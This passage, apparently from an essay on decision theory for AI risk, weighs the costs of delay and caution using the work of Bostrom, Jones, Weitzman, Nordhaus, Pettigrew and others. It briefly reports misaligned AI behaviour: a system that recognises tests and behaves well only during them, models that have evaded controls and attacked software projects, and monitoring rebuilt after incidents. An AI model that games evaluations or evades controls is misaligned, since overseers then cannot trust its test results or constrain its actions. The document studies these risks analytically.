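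Anthropic's customers lost more directly in June. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1 (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System," October 2026). Customers regained the models, but anyone who had needed them for urgent work during those 19 days had missed the chance.

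Ending a restriction does not necessarily restore the earlier situation. The models became available again, but the government did not return to its hands-off role. Lawfare's title describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement. Whether this is a loss depends on how well the government uses its new influence.

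Regulation can also discourage work that nobody later takes up. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. A company can release a finished model after a delay, but an invention that nobody pursued is much harder to recover.

Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. Delay can slowly reduce an action's benefits or make people miss the moment when it would have worked. The 2026 interruptions each lasted less than three weeks, so they show that developers can recover from a short pause but give little evidence about a pause lasting years.

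### Bostrom on very long delays

If too much caution lasted for years, the main permanent loss would be the lives of people whom better technology could have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered this loss from two very different points of view.

Bostrom (2003) estimated that, even on his most conservative estimate, humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delays settling our galactic supercluster. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a catastrophe could remove that whole future. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

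Bostrom's argument strongly supports caution without assuming that excess caution can be undone. The people who might have lived during a 10-million-year delay would never exist. Delay is the better mistake only because it wastes much less of the future than an existential catastrophe would.

He made an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive. They would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before advanced technology can save them.

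Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the consequences of that exception. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day already. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching when:

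(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Here x is the risk that everyone dies, and the condition holds when x is below about 97%.

Bostrom's 97% threshold is much higher than the 4.5% at which the developer in the running example stops deploying with safeguards, but both equal the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss. For Bostrom, success adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400. For the developer, success adds 95 units and failure takes away 2,000, so it is 95/2,095. Bostrom's threshold is so high because the gain he expects for each living person is much larger than the 40 years of life he counts as the loss.

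If superintelligence extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. The threshold also depends on how much people value the distant future. Under the formula in Bostrom's appendix, discounting future years by 3% a year lowers it from 97% to about 44%, even if success brings the full 1,400 years.

### How long to wait if safety is improving

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's later models also allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. If p₀ is the risk from launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it, the best delay is:

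t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. A result below zero means that people should launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
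| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When research reduces the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile if the starting risk is above about 19%. When it reduces the risk by 50% a year, that threshold falls to about 3.4%. People have little reason to wait if progress is very slow, and they don't have to wait long if it is very fast.

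Bostrom says that his overall conclusion holds when the assumptions change, but slow safety progress is an important exception. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years when he discounts the future by 3% a year. It falls back to zero if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Relying on either answer would require firm views about the value of distant years.

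In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. The best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

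Bostrom also considers a case where the starting risk is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is another example of option value, and Bostrom finds that testing always improves the expected result. But his model assumes that test results reflect the system's actual risk. If a misaligned system can recognise a test and behave well, a pass is weaker evidence of safety and a pause to run more tests is worth less.

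### Häggström's reply

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it alarming that someone known for warning about existential risk would publish such an argument. He calls the focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom and objects that the paper leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom had already made the exception for living people in 2003, but Häggström is right that leaving out future generations largely determines the answer. Bostrom had earlier calculated that someone who counts all future lives equally would accept a delay of millions of years for a small reduction in risk.

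Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being while mostly ignoring what they want. Many people care about what happens after their deaths. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He is guessing about public opinion, but he has found a weak point in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom assumes people are mildly reluctant to gamble with their remaining years, which makes his recommended delays somewhat longer. Stronger reluctance could change his answer much more.

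Finally, Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. Launching a system that might kill everyone creates a new danger for people who never accepted it, so it isn't equivalent to delaying superintelligence without the consent of people with fatal illnesses.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Applying the 97% threshold to an ordinary new model would be especially misleading. Holding one model back for a month doesn't cause 170,000 deaths a day, because the model wouldn't have prevented those deaths. The developer has to estimate how many lives this model would save that an older one wouldn't.

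### Wealth and longer lives

Jones, whose later work on safety spending appeared earlier, studied how much risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ extinction risk

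The right side is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so society should start using AI. As people grow richer, they value another year of life more highly compared with further consumption, and at some point they should stop. How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which also measures how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal:

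| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, a person's well-being has an upper limit no matter how rich they become. People who are already comfortable would therefore gain little from more wealth, while dying would cost them a great deal of well-being. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition falls to 5, and society should stop at once even with risk aversion of 1.

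People would accept more risk from AI if it also lengthened their lives. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considers a one-time gamble in which AI either kills everyone or brings 10% growth. People with risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept at most about a 2% risk for the growth alone. If AI also halved death rates, even those with risk aversion of 3 would accept about 25%. To each person, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so a large reduction in one risk can make up for an increase in the other.

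Jones and Bostrom therefore agree on what would make long delays harmful, though their models differ. If an AI model mainly helps people produce and consume more, people who are already well off lose little when its developer holds it back. If it would soon prevent many deaths, the developer needs a better reason to wait. Both count extinction only as a loss to people alive now or to a population of constant value, so neither calculation settles what we owe to future generations.

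Houlden extends Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing to make AI safer. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pauses were worthwhile, though not under every set of assumptions.

### Rivals who do not wait

A developer can also lose an opportunity because someone else acts first. In the discussion of maximin, a careless rival caused 3,000 units of harm if the developer held back. Suppose waiting gives this rival an extra chance r of going first. Waiting before a guarded deployment then pays only when:

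1,200p − 10 > 3,000r

Even a small chance, r, that waiting provokes a reckless release can cancel the value of a useful study. If the probability of misalignment is 3%, waiting is worthwhile only when r is below about 0.9%, and if the probability is 1%, r must be below about 0.07%.

Harm from a rival's model gives a developer reason to hurry only if waiting would add to that harm. If the rival would release its model regardless, the harm happens whether the developer waits or not. A developer that cites competition should explain how releasing its own model would stop the rival from doing damage. Customers might choose the safer product, for example, but a rival determined to catch up may work faster.

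Bostrom thinks the safest way for a leading developer to pause is to use up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If the study in the running example takes longer than that, the developer needs an agreement with its rivals or a rule that covers all of them.

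Wider pauses last longer but can do more permanent damage. Bostrom warns that work may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. And a temporary ban may become permanent, for instance if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they are more a reason to design a pause carefully than evidence that pauses usually fail.

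Developers can also abandon caution before they ever use it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in November when they declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO". Anthropic can still choose to pause, but rivals and governments can no longer rely on its promise to do so, and they may trust a new promise less. That trust would matter if several companies had to pause together.

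### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

Safeguards might also backfire by succeeding for a while. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Giving her the chalk makes the fall more dangerous. Their argument about AI has four premises:

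- A safety failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the time of that failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the conclusion seems wrong and it is hard to say which premise to reject.

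They expect some people to answer that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect protection requires precise control, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if protection and danger grew at the same rate, protection could briefly fall behind by chance, and that would be enough for a disaster.

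The running example shows how much depends on a failure being certain. Safeguards avert a loss of 8,000 from a misaligned model. Suppose a later, more powerful system fails with probability s because people avoided this early failure, and that the later loss is k times as large. The safeguards then reduce the total expected loss if:

s × k < 1

If the later failure is certain, the safeguards are harmful whenever that failure is worse than the earlier one. If its probability is 30%, the later failure must be more than about 3.3 times as bad for the safeguards to be harmful. Nobody knows how likely or how bad the later failure would be, but the argument against the safeguards is much weaker for a developer who thinks people might learn to prevent it.

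The calculation also assumes that the early failure would prevent the later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town and then a city. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill more people. We should still save the village, because the town and the city are in danger either way. Similarly, safeguards against an early AI disaster would be harmful only if that disaster would have protected us from later ones.

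Cappelen and colleagues answer that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. But when others suggest that people will learn from AI failures, they object that human institutions learn too slowly to keep up. These replies are in some tension, since slow learning also makes an early disaster less likely to save anyone later. They also suggest that safety measures could attract more funding to AI and so bring a catastrophe closer. This is a more plausible way for safeguards to do harm, and it doesn't require anyone to learn from a disaster.

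In a reply to a related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives three further reasons not to rely on accidents. First, an accident would have to be severe enough to make governments act but not so severe that humanity couldn't recover. Second, some dangers build up across many connected systems, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis, and cause no serious accident until it is too late. Third, a regulator who deliberately allowed an accident to win support for a ban would be using its victims as a means to help others.

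The climber analogy fits some safeguards better than others. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea, because the climber could grab them to slow her fall. Limits on what a model can reach are like those handles, since they reduce the damage when other protections fail. Monitoring can also warn developers without a disaster, as when OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after incidents with its long-running model. A developer who only blocks the behavior behind such incidents and then builds a more powerful model is closer to handing the climber more chalk.

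## Can worst-case reasoning justify unlimited costs?

Safeguards, delay and refusal to deploy all require giving something up, and critics object that worst-case reasoning sets no limit on how much. A developer who follows maximin would hold a model back whether it was worth 100 units or 100 million, because the rule compares only worst outcomes. A developer who uses expected value counts the benefits, but a large enough loss can outweigh any benefit even if it is very unlikely. And a society that accepts one large sacrifice for safety may face countless other hazards for which people can make the same argument.

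### How much a safeguard can be worth

In the running example, expected value does set a limit. The safeguards avert 8,000 units of harm if the model is misaligned. Compared with deploying bare, they are worth giving up at most c units of an aligned model's value, where:

c(1 − p) = 8,000p

c is about 8 if p is 0.1% and about 81 if p is 1%. At 1%, however, holding back is slightly better than deploying without safeguards, which lowers the limit to about 80. The safeguards in the example give up only 5 units, so they are worth having in both cases. Safeguards that gave up 50 units would be worth having at 1% but not at 0.1%.

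Now suppose all the harm is a thousand times as large, so that a misaligned model does 10 million units of damage without safeguards and 2 million with them. If the chance of misalignment is 0.1%, the formula gives about 8,000 units. But the developer can avoid the whole loss by not using the model, giving up only the 100 units it is worth. So the developer never has a reason to sacrifice more than the model is worth, however large the loss.

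With the larger harm, the developer reaches that limit at a much lower probability. Holding back is best when p is above about 0.005%, or one chance in 21,000, compared with 4.5% for the original harm. The worry for a single model is therefore that a developer will give up something valuable because of a very small probability.

A limit of 100 units sounds reasonable for one product, but the limit rules out very little when the activity is advanced AI as a whole. It then equals the value of everything that AI could ever do for people. In Bostrom's model, for example, successful superintelligence adds 1,360 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive.

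The limit also depends on having a safe option, and no single company or government can withhold AI from the whole world. Suppose the developer withholds its model, but there is a 0.1% chance that a careless rival releases a similar one and causes 3 million units of harm. An agreement that stopped the rival would be worth 3,000 units, or 30 times the value of the developer's model. The objection that worst-case reasoning justifies unlimited costs is therefore more serious for measures that protect a whole society than for safeguards on one model.

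### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed how expected value can break down when nobody knows how large a loss could be. His main example is climate change, but he also lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers that might be comparable.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm, a 0.1% chance of causing 100,000, a 0.01% chance of causing 1 million, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 100 units to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the chance fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the possibilities would add 100, 10, 1 and so on, for a total of about 111.

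A probability distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman defines this as falling more slowly than exponentially.

He argues that ignorance itself makes tails fat. Let today's consumption be 1 and future consumption be e^Y, so that a very negative Y is a catastrophe. The amount that people would give up today for a little more consumption in the future is, on average:

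E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

Here β discounts the future and η measures risk aversion. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average is finite, because the curve's tail shrinks faster than e^(−ηY) grows. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t tail shrinks so slowly that the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of them.

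Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some level D. He derives D from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

If η is 2, D is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. The dismal theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as λ grows, however many observations there are. Analysts can always remove the infinity by choosing a floor for consumption, but their answer may then depend heavily on a number they have little evidence for.

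Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has. He called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", wondered whether it would freeze all progress if taken too literally, and admitted that he didn't know how much extra caution it justified. He also thought it mattered less where people already had good reason to believe extreme harm was very unlikely. Asteroid strikes are an example, because astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions.

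Frontier AI has neither a long record nor a well-understood theory, so in this respect it is closer to climate change than to asteroids. Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than the other dangers on his list, though he described this as perhaps little more than intuition. The running example also hides the problem, because its −10,000 is an average, and using it assumes that the tail is thin enough for an average to exist.

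Limits on what a model can access have an extra advantage here because they cap the harm it can actually cause, rather than only excluding extreme losses from the analyst's calculation.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economics of climate change, thought the theorem applied much less widely than Weitzman suggested. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that its conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

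Nordhaus used a simpler model, in which the chance of very low consumption c is roughly proportional to c^k, so that a small k means a fat tail. If α is risk aversion, expected utility is finite when:

2 + k − α > 0

The condition holds when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but not when α is 3.5 and k is 1. A fat tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

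The infinite loss also requires that utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found this assumption unrealistic. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit Earth. With this kind of utility function, society should pay even if the probability of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, he argued, societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it is extremely expensive.

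Weitzman's λ can produce a similarly moderate answer. If λ is 100, removing a one-in-10-billion risk is worth about a hundred-millionth of a year's consumption. For a world that consumes $100 trillion a year, that is $1 million, far less than $10 trillion.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss doesn't help anyone choose between two measures unless they know how each measure changes it. For example, if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much people spend on deflection.

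Nordhaus suggested checking whether the recommended policy settles as analysts consider rarer and rarer disasters. Suppose builders who plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years keep their buildings 100 metres from a fault. If they repeat the analysis with rarer earthquakes and the recommended distance soon levels off, they have a usable answer. If the distance keeps rising to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres without ever levelling off, there is no best policy. Nordhaus thought nobody had yet found a clear real case where this happens, but he still wanted analysts to watch for one.

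In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that his basic ideas did not depend on the particular mathematics. Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his own climate models, so Weitzman argued that if these functions could give extreme results, there was reason to doubt the models' moderate conclusions too. Several formulas can fit the damage expected from mild warming but give enormously different estimates for severe warming.

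Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, and Weitzman seems right that choosing a cut-off doesn't remove the uncertainty. A developer can apply Nordhaus's earthquake check to the payoff table. If p is 1%, increasing the harm from 10,000 units to 100,000 changes the best option from guarded deployment to holding back. Increasing it further doesn't change the decision, because the developer is already holding back.

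### Pascal's mugging

Tiny probabilities of enormous losses also cause trouble even when the losses are finite. Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom retold it in 2009 as a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet.

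A mugger could also threaten the developer. If the developer thinks the threat has a one in a trillion chance of being real, a threat of more than 100 trillion units of harm outweighs the 100 units the model is worth.

The developer can resist if the probability it assigns to a threat falls at least as fast as the threat grows. This is sensible when dealing with muggers, who can name any number they like. It is less clearly sensible for a hazard with a known mechanism, because the size of the harm then depends on the world rather than on what someone chose to say.

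Philosophers call a way of choosing fanatical if a tiny chance of a good enough outcome always beats a modest certain benefit. Most people don't want to be fanatical, but the alternatives are awkward too. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone with one year left to live who can make a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the years of life on offer by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

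Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10^21. Someone who makes every swap is reckless, and someone who stops at any point is timid because they turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

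Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) presents another difficulty for people who reject fanaticism. Their choice between two present options can depend on their beliefs about the quality of life in ancient Egypt, which neither option can affect.

These results make it unlikely that any rule will give comfortable answers in every imaginable case. They are much less troubling for a developer who puts the chance of misalignment at 1%. Someone can be unsure what to do about a one-in-a-trillion threat and still see good reason to give up 5 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing another 8,000.

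### Many hazards at once

Sunstein describes a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. It also faces the same number of hazards that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of 1% to 90%. The society can remove any hazard at a high price. Under maximin, it spends its money on the catastrophic hazards and may have nothing left to remove an extremely bad hazard that has a 90% chance of happening.

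If each precaution takes 5% of the remaining income, the society keeps about 60% of its income after 10 precautions, 36% after 20 and practically nothing after 1,000.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that requiring each precaution to pass its own cost-benefit test does not solve this when the precautions are large. Suppose two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve what people consume then. If there were only one, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent it. With two, preventing one is worth 40%, because the other would leave people poorer and make each further loss hurt more. But preventing both is worth only 60%, less than the 80% found by adding the two separate values.

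If preventing each of two identical catastrophes costs 35%, each measure passes the test on its own. On Martin and Pindyck's scale, where higher is better, welfare is −5 if people do nothing, −4.73 if they prevent both and −4.62 if they prevent only one, so they should prevent one and accept the other.

In the fuller model, society should choose the set of catastrophes to prevent that maximises:

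(1 + sum of the benefits B) / product of the costs (1 + K)

B and K measure the benefit and cost of preventing each catastrophe in terms of utility. The benefits add up, while the costs multiply because each new sacrifice is taken from what remains after the earlier ones. Once society has decided to prevent one catastrophe, with benefit B₁, it should prevent a second only if the benefit of doing so is more than (1 + B₁) times the cost.

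This limits Sunstein's long list. Suppose there are many small catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should prevent only about 17 of them if risk aversion is 2, and six if it is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven dangers, which did not include AI: a mega-virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes.

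| Risk aversion | Separate values added together | Value of preventing all seven | Leave unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% of consumption | 34% of consumption | Climate catastrophe, earthquakes |
| 4 | 91% of consumption | 44% of consumption | Bioterrorism, storms, earthquakes |

Preventing any one of these dangers, considered alone, is worth the cost, but society should still not prevent all of them. With greater risk aversion, climate catastrophe becomes one of the dangers to prevent, because it is unlikely but severe.

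Safeguards on a single model cost too little for other catastrophic risks to affect whether they are justified. Those risks do matter for spending as large as the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, which Jones calculated for AI alone. If society already spends heavily on preventing pandemics, AI measures have to meet a higher standard. But any catastrophes society leaves unprevented make preventing an AI catastrophe more valuable, so considering the dangers together doesn't always reduce the right amount to spend on AI.

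### Ways to limit the cost

A bound on utility would defeat the mugger's argument. If no outcome can be worse than −10 million units, avoiding a threat with a one in a trillion chance of being real is worth at most 0.00001 units. Savage's axioms, the basis of the view that people act on personal probabilities, also give a formal reason to accept a bound, because Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that they imply one.

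But someone has to choose the bound. If the worst possible outcome is −10,000, the developer should add safeguards when p is above 0.06%. If it is −10 million and a misaligned model would cause it, the threshold is a thousand times lower. And a person whose losses are already near the bound hardly cares about further harm, a form of the timidity Beckstead and Thomas describe.

A finite willingness to pay sets a similar limit in terms that governments already use. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, get finite answers because they put a monetary value on each life. The limit requires a finite price for reducing the risk, because a society that can't spend more than it has could still spend nearly all its income on preventing one improbable asteroid impact.

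Weitzman warned that any estimate of λ for a climate catastrophe would be accurate to within a factor of ten at best. If λ is 100, removing a one in 10,000 risk of destruction is worth about 1% of a year's consumption, and if λ is 1,000, it is worth about 10%. Both amounts are finite, but they would lead to very different budgets.

People could also ignore any danger below some threshold of plausibility. Weitzman objected to treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero. A numerical threshold also lets many small risks add up, which was one of Shlegeris's reasons for assuming the worst. If every developer ignores a risk just below the threshold, nobody takes precautions against the combined risk.

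A threshold works better if it requires evidence of a mechanism for the harm. The mugger has offered no reason to think he can carry out his threat. Misaligned models have evaded controls and attacked real software projects, so a developer has some evidence for the early steps of a harmful sequence, but much less that those steps would lead to a catastrophe.

Steel's proportionality requirement does less to limit the total cost if regulators apply it to one precaution at a time. In Sunstein's example, the society can afford each precaution on its own, but paying for all of them ruins it. Regulators would have to apply the requirement to all their precautions together.

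The most useful way for a developer to limit safeguards is to credit each one only with the risk it removes. Suppose the developer gives up another 5 units for each safeguard, and each averts 80% of the remaining harm. If p is 1%, the first safeguard averts an expected loss of 80 units, the second 16 and the third only 3.2. The third averts less than the 5 units given up for it, so the developer should stop after two.

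If all the harm is a thousand times as large, the developer should stop after seven safeguards, which together give up 35 units. That is only five more safeguards than at the original stakes, because each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. This result depends on the safeguards failing independently. If a model that can get past one can get past them all, extra safeguards give up more value without adding much protection, and with stakes this large the developer should hold the model back.

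### Is the risk from AI a tiny probability?

People who worry about AI often answer the comparison with Pascal's mugging by pointing out that their probability estimates aren't tiny. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole subject depends on tiny probabilities. Many published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are between 0.1% and 25%, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks.

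However, the value of a particular measure depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on the size of the total risk. In the earlier example, 200 models contributed equally to a 10% risk of catastrophe. Safeguards that avert 80% of one model's contribution lower the total by about 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,500, which is still an ordinary sort of probability. If all 200 developers used such safeguards, the total would fall from 10% to about 2%.

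A small research project is harder to defend in this way. On Shulman and Thornley's valuation, a $10 million project is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 65 million. Hardly anyone could tell whether a project had done that or had raised the risk by the same amount, for instance by helping developers build more capable models. Even if the total risk were 10%, the case for the project would still depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

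Funders can reduce this problem by judging projects in groups, because they can at least ask whether a whole programme has improved monitoring or led to safer decisions about which models to release.

### When caution favours extinction

All these limits are meant to stop people from paying too much to prevent a catastrophe. Greater caution can also point the other way. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers four possible futures, measured in years of extremely happy human life:

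| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

One imaginary charity lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and another raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The first charity does about a billion units of good in expectation, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one.

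Pettigrew then uses Buchak's method of giving extra weight to bad outcomes. He raises the probability of doing better to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring it. Someone this cautious would value a 50% chance of 100 units about as much as a certain 35. With this weighting, the long miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the long happy one, even though it is 100 times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so the cautious person should prefer the charity that hastens extinction.

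Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves. Choices about extinction affect others, most people dislike risk, and he thinks we should give extra weight to the more cautious among those we might harm. Many readers will see the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, and Pettigrew remains agnostic about whether to accept it.

The result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to other numbers. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, this cautious person would prefer to prevent extinction. The preference also reverses fairly easily at this level of caution if the charities' work makes good futures more likely relative to miserable ones.

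Unlike Pettigrew's first charity, AI safeguards need not make a miserable future more likely. If misaligned systems that people can no longer control could bring about such a future, good safeguards would lower the chance of both misery and extinction, and Pettigrew's cautious person would have more reason to want them. Pettigrew's argument is a much bigger problem for a measure that helps humanity survive without improving the lives that follow.
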